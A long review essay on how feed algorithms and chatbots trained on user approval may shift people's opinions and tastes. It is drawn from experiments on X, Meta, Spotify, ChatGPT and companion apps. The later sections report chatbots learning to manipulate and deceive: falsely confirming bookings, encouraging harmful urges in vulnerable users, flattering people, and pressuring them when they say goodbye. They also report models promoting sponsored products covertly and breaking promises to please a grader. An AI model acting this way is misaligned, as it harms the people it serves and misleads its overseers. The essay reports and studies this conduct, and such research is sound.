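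Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the accounts people followed. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each feed for several hundred participants. About 17 per cent of posts in the algorithmic feed were conservative, compared with 15 per cent in the chronological one. Political activists wrote 27 per cent of posts in the algorithmic feed and 22 per cent in the chronological one, while news organisations wrote 11 per cent in the algorithmic feed and 27 per cent in the chronological one. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60 per cent more conservative posts than those of people who had never switched. Someone who later turns the algorithm off still follows those accounts and so keeps seeing their posts.

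This is good evidence that a feed can change opinions, but weaker evidence of a preference shift. The researchers surveyed people who had switched the algorithm on while it was still running, and did not then switch it off to see whether the new opinions lasted. Even if opinions do last without the algorithm, that may be because the activists' posts keep arriving. The questions also mixed preferences with beliefs. Someone who gives immigration a higher priority may want something different from government, whereas someone who comes to think that prosecutors are persecuting Trump may have changed only her view of the facts.

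The two groups may also have differed from the start, because people had to actively choose the chronological feed. Those who did were slightly older and more likely to have been to college. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who want more control over what they see might also react differently to an algorithm.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

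*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier and much larger experiment, in which researchers worked with Meta to move some users to chronological feeds around the 2020 American election. About 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram took part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Guess works. Those who moved spent far less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change over three months.

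The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Both found that switching an algorithm off did not change political attitudes, and neither found an effect on hostility between the parties. Only the X experiment also tested switching one on, and opinions changed only in that case. Guess and colleagues could not have seen that effect because their participants had all been using the algorithm beforehand.

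It is still unclear whether followed accounts also explain the result on Facebook. Many people there connect mainly with friends and relatives, whom they did not find through the algorithm. Facebook's algorithm in 2020 may also have influenced opinions less than X's did in 2023. To find out, researchers would have to assign new Facebook users to one feed or the other at random, before the algorithm had affected whom they followed.

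Meta also changed the algorithm during the study. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes a letter to *Science* in which five social scientists pointed out that the company had introduced temporary measures against misinformation about voter fraud. The researchers were therefore comparing the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm for part of the study. This matters most for their findings about what people saw, but it may also have made the algorithm's effect on attitudes smaller than usual.

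Whether a study finds an effect also depends on the questions it uses. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* notes that measures of general attitudes often show no change even after large changes to a feed, while questions about specific experiences are better at detecting effects. The X results fit this pattern, since opinions changed on topics in the news but party loyalty did not. Ranking can still affect how people feel about the other party. In 2025 researchers used a browser extension to move hostile and anti-democratic posts down people's X feeds, and feelings towards political opponents warmed by more than two points on a 100-point scale, according to The News Minute's *A few weeks of X’s algorithm can make you more right-wing*.

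Effects too small for the Meta experiment to detect could still add up. The experiment could reliably detect changes in partisan hostility as small as about 0.03 standard deviations. Levi Boxell and colleagues estimate that this hostility grew by about 1.1 standard deviations in the United States over 40 years, or about 0.03 a year. An undetected effect that repeated every few months could therefore account for much of the growth. But hostility had been rising for two decades before social media existed, and it rose fastest among groups that used the internet least, so feeds are unlikely to be the main cause.

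Experiments on individuals also miss any effect that a feed has on everybody. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranked feeds what will spread, which gradually changes what there is to read. A politician who learns that insults get more attention will write more of them, and even followers who use a chronological feed will see them. Both groups would be affected, so comparing them would not reveal the effect.

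### Sleep reminders on a video app

For a week in the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to get people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, most under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random tenth of users, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. It stopped boosting the clips for each user once one had appeared in that person's feed.

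In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The campaign backfired, as late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher and total use 2.18 per cent higher among users with the boost. Only 18 per cent of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the others, so the effect on those who saw one because of the boost must have been much larger. Luo and colleagues estimate that their late-night use nearly doubled. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use in the boosted group was still 3.6 per cent higher, though the difference in total use had disappeared.

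Their explanation is that the system discovered tastes people already had. A recommender that wrongly predicts that someone dislikes celebrity videos will seldom show her any, so it gets little data that could correct the error. The boost showed her one, and when she watched it, the system raised its estimate of her interest and began to show her more. Engineers call this *exploration*, which means trying options that are predicted to do poorly in order to learn from the results.

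Two findings support this account. After the campaign, the platform recommended more videos in categories that celebrity fans already tended to watch, such as games, anime and sport, and a smaller share on subjects such as books and farming. Users also did not watch more live broadcasts, which the video recommender does not select. They probably would have if the celebrities had simply made them fonder of the app.

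But the changes in the mix of videos were small. Celebrity entertainment rose from about 2.03 to 2.06 per cent of recommendations during the campaign, and games from 3.92 to 4.07 per cent. Changes of that size could hardly raise late-night use by 15 per cent on their own. Luo and colleagues suggest that the system also got better at choosing particular videos within each category, which they could not observe directly. They expected the greatest change among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates followed that pattern, but the differences between groups could have been due to chance.

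### Discovering a taste and creating one

Suppose a man would play 30 per cent of the celebrity videos he came across, but his feed misclassifies him as a sports fan and shows him almost none. A reminder from an actor corrects the mistake, and he starts staying up to watch celebrities. A second man would at first play only 10 per cent of such videos, but after several weeks of seeing them he grows fond of the people in them and plays 30 per cent. The platform would record more celebrity videos and later nights in both cases, even though only the second man's preferences have changed.

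To tell the two men apart, a researcher needs to offer them videos the recommender has not picked. The platform could reserve a few places in everyone's feed for videos drawn at random from a fixed list, and record how many of them each person plays before the campaign, just after it and several months later. The first man would play about 30 per cent of the celebrity videos each time, while the second would go from 10 per cent before the campaign to 30 per cent just after it. If the second man still played 30 per cent months after his feed had returned to its old mix, his preference would have shifted.

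Luo and colleagues measured the share of recommended videos that people played. That share rose in nearly every category, including those unrelated to celebrities, and they take this as a sign of better matching. However, the recommender had chosen different videos for the two groups, so the rise could also reflect a greater desire to watch videos in general. The researchers did not survey people about their tastes.

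A feed can harm users even if it only discovers tastes they already have. The first man may have avoided celebrity gossip for years because he knew it would keep him up. After a campaign meant to help him sleep more, he now sleeps less, even though his tastes haven't changed.

### Podcasts on Spotify

An experiment by the music service Spotify comes closer to testing whether tastes last, because the researchers followed people after the recommendations stopped. For two weeks in 2019, Spotify showed a row of ten "Podcasts to Try" to 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. Some saw the shows most popular with people of their age, sex and country, while others saw shows that a model chose based on the music they played. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues found in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* that the personal recommendations increased the number of podcasts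 streamed by 28.9 per cent. The whole increase came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast.

The personal recommendations also narrowed what each listener heard. Holtz and colleagues measured diversity with *Shannon entropy*,

−Σ s ln(s)

where s is the share of a person's listening that goes to each category, such as comedy or true crime. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0. Someone who divides her time equally between two categories scores 0.69, and between four, 1.39. Among people who played at least one podcast, the average score was 11.5 per cent lower with personal recommendations. That comparison is not quite fair, because the recommendations had drawn in many new listeners who might have had narrower tastes anyway. When the researchers estimated the effect on people who would have listened in either case, it was almost the same, at 11.3 per cent. At the same time,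 listeners became less like one another, as we would expect if each was following a different interest.

The recommendations also had a small effect on what people played from other parts of the app, such as the search page. People with personal recommendations played about 10 per cent more podcasts from those parts than people without them, and their choices there were about 3 per cent less diverse. Their tastes might have begun to change, or they might have found a show they liked and searched for the next episode.

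Most of these differences shrank quickly or disappeared after the two-week experiment ended, so the recommendations had changed many choices without much lasting effect on what people listened to. Over the following months, Spotify also changed how prominently it displayed podcasts, which makes the later figures harder to interpret. Years of personal recommendations might have a more lasting effect.

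### Engagement and what people say they want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Twitter's engagement-ranked feed showed people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten posts from each of 806 users' engagement-ranked and chronological feeds, mixed the two sets together, and asked the users whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

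Users liked posts from the engagement-ranked feed slightly more overall than posts from the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political posts less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political posts the algorithm chose were much angrier, and the feed as a whole made people think worse of their political opponents. In Twitter's own tests, people had spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so time spent was a poor measure of whether they wanted the political posts they got.

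The researchers then re-ranked the same posts by what users said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out posts from the other political side. Posts attacking the user's opponents were about as common as before. A feed that follows users' stated wishes may therefore suit them better and still give them a one-sided view of politics. The researchers had only about 20 posts per user to rank, and a platform with millions might find polite posts from the other side that users would like.

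*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 American users of X, recruited in the autumn of 2024, with the values they said they held, such as tradition or caring for others. The accounts people followed tended to express those people's values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended slightly to express opposing values (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans. When the researchers repeated the study, the mismatch persisted for Democrats, but Republicans' feeds matched their values very slightly.

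Replies may be part of the reason. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that did not. X has at times given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so if a user keeps arguing with posts she hates, the algorithm may show her more of them. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say it still needs to be tested in an experiment.

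YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that in a September 2026 poll, 46 per cent of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26 per cent preferred algorithmic ones. Yet about three-quarters of the people in the X experiment had been using the algorithmic feed, probably in many cases because it was the default. The poll's heaviest social media users preferred algorithmic feeds, by 44 per cent to 38. They may have come to like what the algorithm gives them, or people who already liked algorithmic feeds may use social media more.

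### Habit and self-control

People can also want to use an app less than they do. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested this with about 2,000 American smartphone users, paying some of them to cut their use of social media and similar apps for three weeks. Those users still used the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that using them is partly a habit that builds with use and weakens without it.

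Other participants received no such payment but got a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. They chose to use it, and their app use fell by about 16 per cent. Someone who was already spending as much time on an app as she wanted would have no reason to limit it. Using these results and a mathematical model of habit, the economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. That estimate, unlike the observed fall in use, depends on the model.

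Habit is the best evidence here that using a platform can change what someone later feels like doing. A system optimized for long-term engagement can exploit this, because an extra hour of use this week makes an hour next week more likely. But a chronological feed, or a game with no recommender, can also be habit-forming. The study did not separate the effect of ranking from the effect of having an entertaining app on one's phone.

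### How to test whether a system learned to change its users

None of these experiments shows a system that learned to change its users in order to meet its objective. X's algorithm moved opinions to the right, but there is no evidence that it did so because conservatives click more. The shift could be a by-product of promoting posts that already had a lot of engagement. The video platform gained from a campaign that its own staff designed for another purpose, and Spotify's recommendations did not update during the experiment.

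A convincing test would need a platform's cooperation, because outsiders cannot train its recommender or see what it is trained to maximise. The platform could train two versions on the same records, one to maximise use over the next few minutes and the other over the next six months. It would then randomly assign users to them and track their tastes with the randomly chosen items described above. If the long-term version had learned to change users' tastes, it should get less engagement at first, as the simulated political feed did, and more later from users whose tastes had changed. The platform would then give both groups the same feed for several months to see whether any difference in tastes lasted.

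The long-term version might still have changed people's tastes by accident. To check, the engineers could train a third version for the same six-month goal, but on simulated users whose interests stay fixed whatever the system shows them. If the third version then treated real users the same way as the long-term version, the long-term version had probably not learned to exploit its influence on their tastes. If the third version did not show them the items that changed their tastes, that influence was probably part of what the long-term version had learned to use.

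Researchers would also need to know much more about the system than they usually do. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely mostly on participants to report which feed they had used, and the video platform never told Luo and colleagues how large its boost was. Working with a company gives researchers better data but leaves them dependent on it to report changes such as Meta's emergency measures. To measure the effect on what people post, the platform would have to assign whole communities to one version or the other, because users assigned individually would keep reading posts written for both versions.

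## Do chatbots trained on user approval learn to manipulate?

Chatbot companies can record how users respond to each reply, much as social media platforms record clicks, and train the chatbot to get more of the responses the companies want. Because a chatbot writes its own replies, it has many more ways to influence people than a feed does. In simulations, training on users' approval has taught chatbots to lie and to encourage harmful habits. Evidence from chatbots with real users mostly concerns flattery and attempts to prolong conversations.

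### How a heart emoji becomes a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from its AI assistant. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The engineers collected a million replies, each with the conversation that led to it, and selected them so that a tenth had hearts. They used these to train a *reward model*, a second language model that estimates how likely a reply is to get a heart. It can score replies that no user has seen, so the engineers can train the chatbot without waiting for people to react.

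During training, the chatbot wrote four replies to each message. The reward model scored them, and the training software adjusted the chatbot to make replies like the highest-scoring one more likely. Other reward models scored the replies for helpfulness and safety, and the software penalised large departures from the chatbot's original behaviour.

In a live test, a version of Meta's chatbot trained with weights of 0.3 for hearts from users, 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety received 28 per cent more hearts than a version trained without them. With a weight of 0.1 for hearts, the increase was 9.7 per cent. The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When hearts were weighted too heavily, it also kept ending replies with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because people often leave a heart when they say goodbye.

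Companies can use other signals in the same way, counting a reply as a success if the user writes back, returns the next day or buys something. Distant outcomes are harder to use, because whether someone comes back next month depends on many replies and many other things. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the assistant in their second week.

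### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave the first detailed demonstration that training on user approval can produce manipulation, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In four settings, they used other language models to play the users and rate the chatbot's replies. After each round of conversations, they made well-rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, then collected new conversations with the updated chatbot.

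| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | To encourage the urge |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | No mention of the failure | To claim it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
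| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree with even extreme opinions |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from Google, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned it too.

As with the simulated feeds, the researchers had built in the weakness that the system exploited. They acknowledge that real people seeking therapy would not all reward a chatbot for encouraging a relapse, so they ran the therapy setting again with a mixture of users. Some users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, and these users still rewarded it for encouraging their harmful urges. The others seemed independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else sensible advice. It also learned to single out vulnerable users when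 their descriptions did not say that they were gullible.

An example with invented numbers shows why training favours this. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are vulnerable. Sensible advice gets a thumbs-up from 60 per cent of ordinary users and 30 per cent of vulnerable ones. Encouragement gets one from 5 per cent of ordinary users and 80 per cent of vulnerable ones. Giving everyone sensible advice gets 594 approvals, and encouraging everyone gets 65. A chatbot that encourages the vulnerable users and gives the rest sensible advice gets 604. To do this, it needs only a clue in the conversation about which kind of user it is talking to.

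A false booking confirmation is deceptive by any ordinary definition, but it is less clear that the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone, which Susser and colleagues would require to call it manipulation. When the researchers had the chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often considered deceiving people for those people's own good. Such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so it cannot settle whether the chatbot intended to manipulate.

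The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so a chatbot doesn't need long conversations to learn manipulation if a lie can earn a good rating immediately. The researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, but training became too unstable to increase the harm. For reasons of cost and ethics, they used no real users, so they could not test whether manipulation changes people's lasting preferences. They cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and others from about the same time, in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead the people checking their answers.

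### Why safety training and filtering fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard examples of safe behaviour into the training. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, they did not reduce the harmful behaviour much. But they improved the chatbot's scores on published tests for flattery and toxic language, which could convince a developer that the problem was gone. When 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the original training, without the safe examples, had not changed those scores, probably because the tests contained nothing like the conversations in which the chatbot misbehaved.

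The researchers then used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge the conversations, and trained only on those it didn't consider harmful. This often helped more, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the judge recognised most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned to be harmful from borderline conversations that the judge had allowed. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about its success and learned to steer people away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge was worse at recognising this subtler behaviour. A current model would probably be a better judge, but it would also have to judge more capable chatbots.

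### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model that made the chatbot *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably increased sycophancy because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI had not intended its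 training to make the model sycophantic.

OpenAI did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings from the other changes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds a similar gap in earlier research. Some kinds of sycophancy increase after training on human ratings, but most of the evidence is observational, and it is often unclear how much of the increase comes from the learned reward and how much from the method used to maximise it.

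The warning signs before the release were weak. OpenAI's checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. An advertiser or feed designer who relied only on a user trial like this one would have made the same decision.

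In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if people tire of flattery. But Carroll and colleagues showed with simulated users that optimizing for satisfaction over a longer period can also reward a system for changing what satisfies people.

### Companion apps and longer conversations

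Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends, lovers or fictional characters, and the apps earn more when people keep talking. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company Chai tried to lengthen conversations. Chai trained a reward model on records of whether users kept talking after a reply or asked the chatbot to try again. The chatbot then wrote four possible replies each time, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. This method selected engaging replies without retraining the chatbot to write them.

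In live tests, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70 per cent. A separate 30-day experiment compared three versions of the reward model with an app that had none.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
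| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that prolonged conversations most was the least effective at bringing people back a month later. A reply can apparently keep someone talking without making the app more attractive, so a company that judges replies only by conversation length may reward ones that don't help even its own business. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talked longer because they were enjoying themselves and did not examine whether any of the selected replies were manipulative.

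Meta has since gone further with the characters it offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions, each retrained to be more engaging. In a week-long test, the most successful version raised a measure of engagement depth by 19.4 per cent. The main reward was based on trained annotators' comparisons of replies, because the engineers found users' behaviour too noisy.

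### What companion apps do when people say goodbye

A user who says goodbye has told the chatbot that she wants to leave, so an attempt to keep her talking is easier to recognise as pressure. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps, with 200 conversations for each. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a goodbye and recorded the reply. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, some implied that the chatbot would suffer alone, and some offered a secret or a selfie.

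| App | Manipulative replies to goodbyes |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The five apps other than Flourish, a mental-health app run by a public benefit corporation, averaged 37.4 per cent. De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether training, developers' instructions or accident produced these replies. Chai, which had openly selected replies for engagement two years earlier, had the lowest rate of the five, so a company's interest in engagement does not predict the behaviour very well. A model playing a possessive lover may also write possessive lines simply because such characters do in fiction.

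To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave each person a randomly assigned, scripted reply. On average, people who got a plain farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent another 0.2 messages, while people who were told the chatbot had one more thing to say stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Guilt-inducing and forceful replies also kept people chatting, but had a smaller effect.

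The relative increase is very large, but the extra time was less than a minute and a half. Curiosity explained the effect of the promised secret, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other lines. People did not stay because they enjoyed it, and guilt explained none of the effect, even after lines that seemed designed to cause it. In a sample of people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. The lines changed what people did next but not what they wanted. The study did not track whether people used companion apps more afterwards.

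### Training on sales, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to win customers would make it less honest. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote competing sales pitches for real products, and 20 simulated customers with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou trained each model on the winning pitches and the customers' comments. They did the same with campaign statements judged by simulated voters and social media posts judged by simulated readers. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for false claims. The table shows how often each trained model beat its untrained version, and how many of its messages contained misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for the other tasks).

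| Task and model | Contests won after training | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims increased in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. El and Zou rewarded the models only for winning, so the deception was a side effect. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons.

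The paper's headline figures make the trade-off look more alarming. The 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, for example, is a change from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent of Llama's pitches. That is far too small to explain why Llama won more often. The additional misleading pitches would account for only about 0.3 of the 5.9 points Llama gained, even if every one had turned a loss into a win. Unless GPT-4o missed most of the deception, the models mainly learned to write more appealing messages and became slightly less honest. Qwen's posts are more worrying, because false claims nearly tripled.

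### Do models learn to please whoever grades them?

A model that learns to flatter may have picked up a narrow habit, or it may have learned to work out what its grader rewards and do that. The second would be harder to correct, because the model could behave well whenever it expected a grader to reward good behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for the second possibility in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

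They trained two copies of each version on invented articles and memos. One copy's documents said that the automatic grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished by any means. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor not to use a certain tool. If only the developers' wishes guided the model's behavior, it should have kept the promise more often when its documents said that the leaders valued honesty.

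*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that, as training went on, whether a model kept its promise depended more on what documents said the grader rewarded. A version from late in training broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The researchers also tested cases where the grader and users differed on harmless matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the course of training, the models sided more with the grader, while their choices between users and OpenAI's leaders changed much less.

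This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader, at least on tasks like these. The trend was clear in some of the programming tests and weak in others, and none of the versions tested was the released o3. In addition, the grader was a program that checked code, so the experiment does not show that training on thumbs-up ratings has the same effect. If such training does, a chatbot would learn to seek high ratings even when the user would be better off with an answer she liked less.

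### Can developers catch and reverse it?

OpenAI noticed the problem with GPT-4o over the weekend after the release, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then added tests for sycophancy to its checks and said it would block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour, even if users seemed to like the model. Meta's engineers could likewise see the effects of rewarding hearts and give them less weight. These cases are good evidence that developers can undo such training when its effects are obvious.

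Companies also have a commercial reason to limit such manipulation. De Freitas and colleagues showed another 1,137 people one of the chatbot's replies to a goodbye and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 for a plain reply, 70 for a needy one and 74 for one in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm. It was only 43 when the chatbot promised one more thing to say, the reply that had kept people talking longest. People rated that reply as more manipulative than a plain one, but it did not seem to make them more likely to leave. The fear of losing customers should therefore discourage clumsy manipulation more than the most effective kind.

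Manipulation of a small minority would be harder to catch. If 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, a reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one with a vulnerable user. If one user in a thousand were vulnerable, the chance would be about 10 per cent, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the manipulation. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend that developers inspect suspicious conversations from the training data. Outside researchers seldom have access to those conversations.

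## How far can a chatbot steer what people buy?

Training on users' approval may teach a chatbot to influence people in ways nobody asked for, but a company can also tell its chatbot to promote a product. In an experiment with an online bookshop, that instruction more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. OpenAI now sells advertising in ChatGPT but says that advertisers have no influence on the chatbot's answers, so its current system works quite differently from the most persuasive chatbots in the experiment.

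### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, at first only to some adult users in the United States. By 21 October the ads had reached 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* cites an estimate that only about 60,000 advertisers were active in early October, so many had probably tried ChatGPT ads and stopped.

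OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that the company's advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by August, which is less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's weekly users. AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future* mentions a goal of $100 billion by 2030. To approach that, OpenAI would have to show far more ads or make each one worth much more to advertisers, who pay more for ads that change what people buy.

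OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the company's rules for advertisements. OpenAI labels them, keeps them visually separate from ChatGPT's answers, and shows them only on the free plan and the cheapest paid one. It doesn't show them to users it believes are under 18, or next to conversations about health or politics. The label has become harder to spot, however. AdExchanger reports that the first advertisements sat in a shaded box with "sponsored" at the top, while the latest have no box and a small label to one side.

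A separate language model, which OpenAI calls the orchestrator, chooses the advertisements. According to AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*, the orchestrator summarises the conversation, looks for products that might help the user, and only then considers advertisers' bids. A lower bid can win if the orchestrator rates the product as more relevant. If the user allows it, the system also draws on past conversations, so someone who talked about a hiking trip last week might see an offer on hiking shoes while asking for help with a work email.

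OpenAI describes this mostly as a way of choosing the audience. But advertisers can also let AI adapt their headlines to the conversation, according to CNA's *OpenAI tests advertiser-sponsored agents, expands AI tools for ChatGPT ads*. Two newer products give a chatbot a larger part in the sale. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced tests of one of them, Sponsored Agents, which are chatbots that represent a business and talk to people who click on its ad. OpenAI labels these agents and keeps them out of the user's original conversation.

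The other product is "dots", an assistant that makes suggestions without being asked and can buy things once the user approves. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant* reported in December 2026 that OpenAI does not use information from a user's dot to target ads, but would not rule out putting ads in the assistant later.

Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to help select the posts and advertisements they see on its platforms. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep its chatbot, Claude, free of advertising.

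### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what happens when a chatbot promotes products in its answers. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles priced between $3 and $10. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The sponsored books were a random fifth of those shown, so on average they were no better or worse than the others.

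Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The rest told a chatbot what they wanted, and it showed them five books at a time in a row they could swipe through, with the sponsored one first. For one group of chatbot users, the chatbot used the catalogue's neutral descriptions. For the other three, the researchers told it to persuade people to pick the sponsored book. One of these three groups also got a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. For another, the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

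| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Kept the book instead of taking $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | 33% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% | 30% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | 38% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | 39% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | 38% |

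People who chose at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the rate by 34 percentage points over the neutral chatbot, so nearly half of the people who would otherwise have picked an unsponsored book switched to a sponsored one.

Each chatbot user talked to one of five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences in how well the models persuaded people. Stronger models have since overtaken all five.

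### Why placement did so little

Each search page listed ten books, and the software picked two of them to go at the top, so sponsored books moved only a short distance. On a real shopping site, a seller can pay to move a product from the twentieth page to the first, where far more people will see it. The 22.4 per cent therefore probably understates how much ordinary paid placement can affect choices, and the paper's claim that chatbot persuasion "nearly triples" that effect probably overstates the chatbot's advantage.

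The neutral chatbot showed so few books that people could easily look at all of them. Being first in a row of five gives a book little advantage when people can swipe to the other four and every description comes from the same catalogue.

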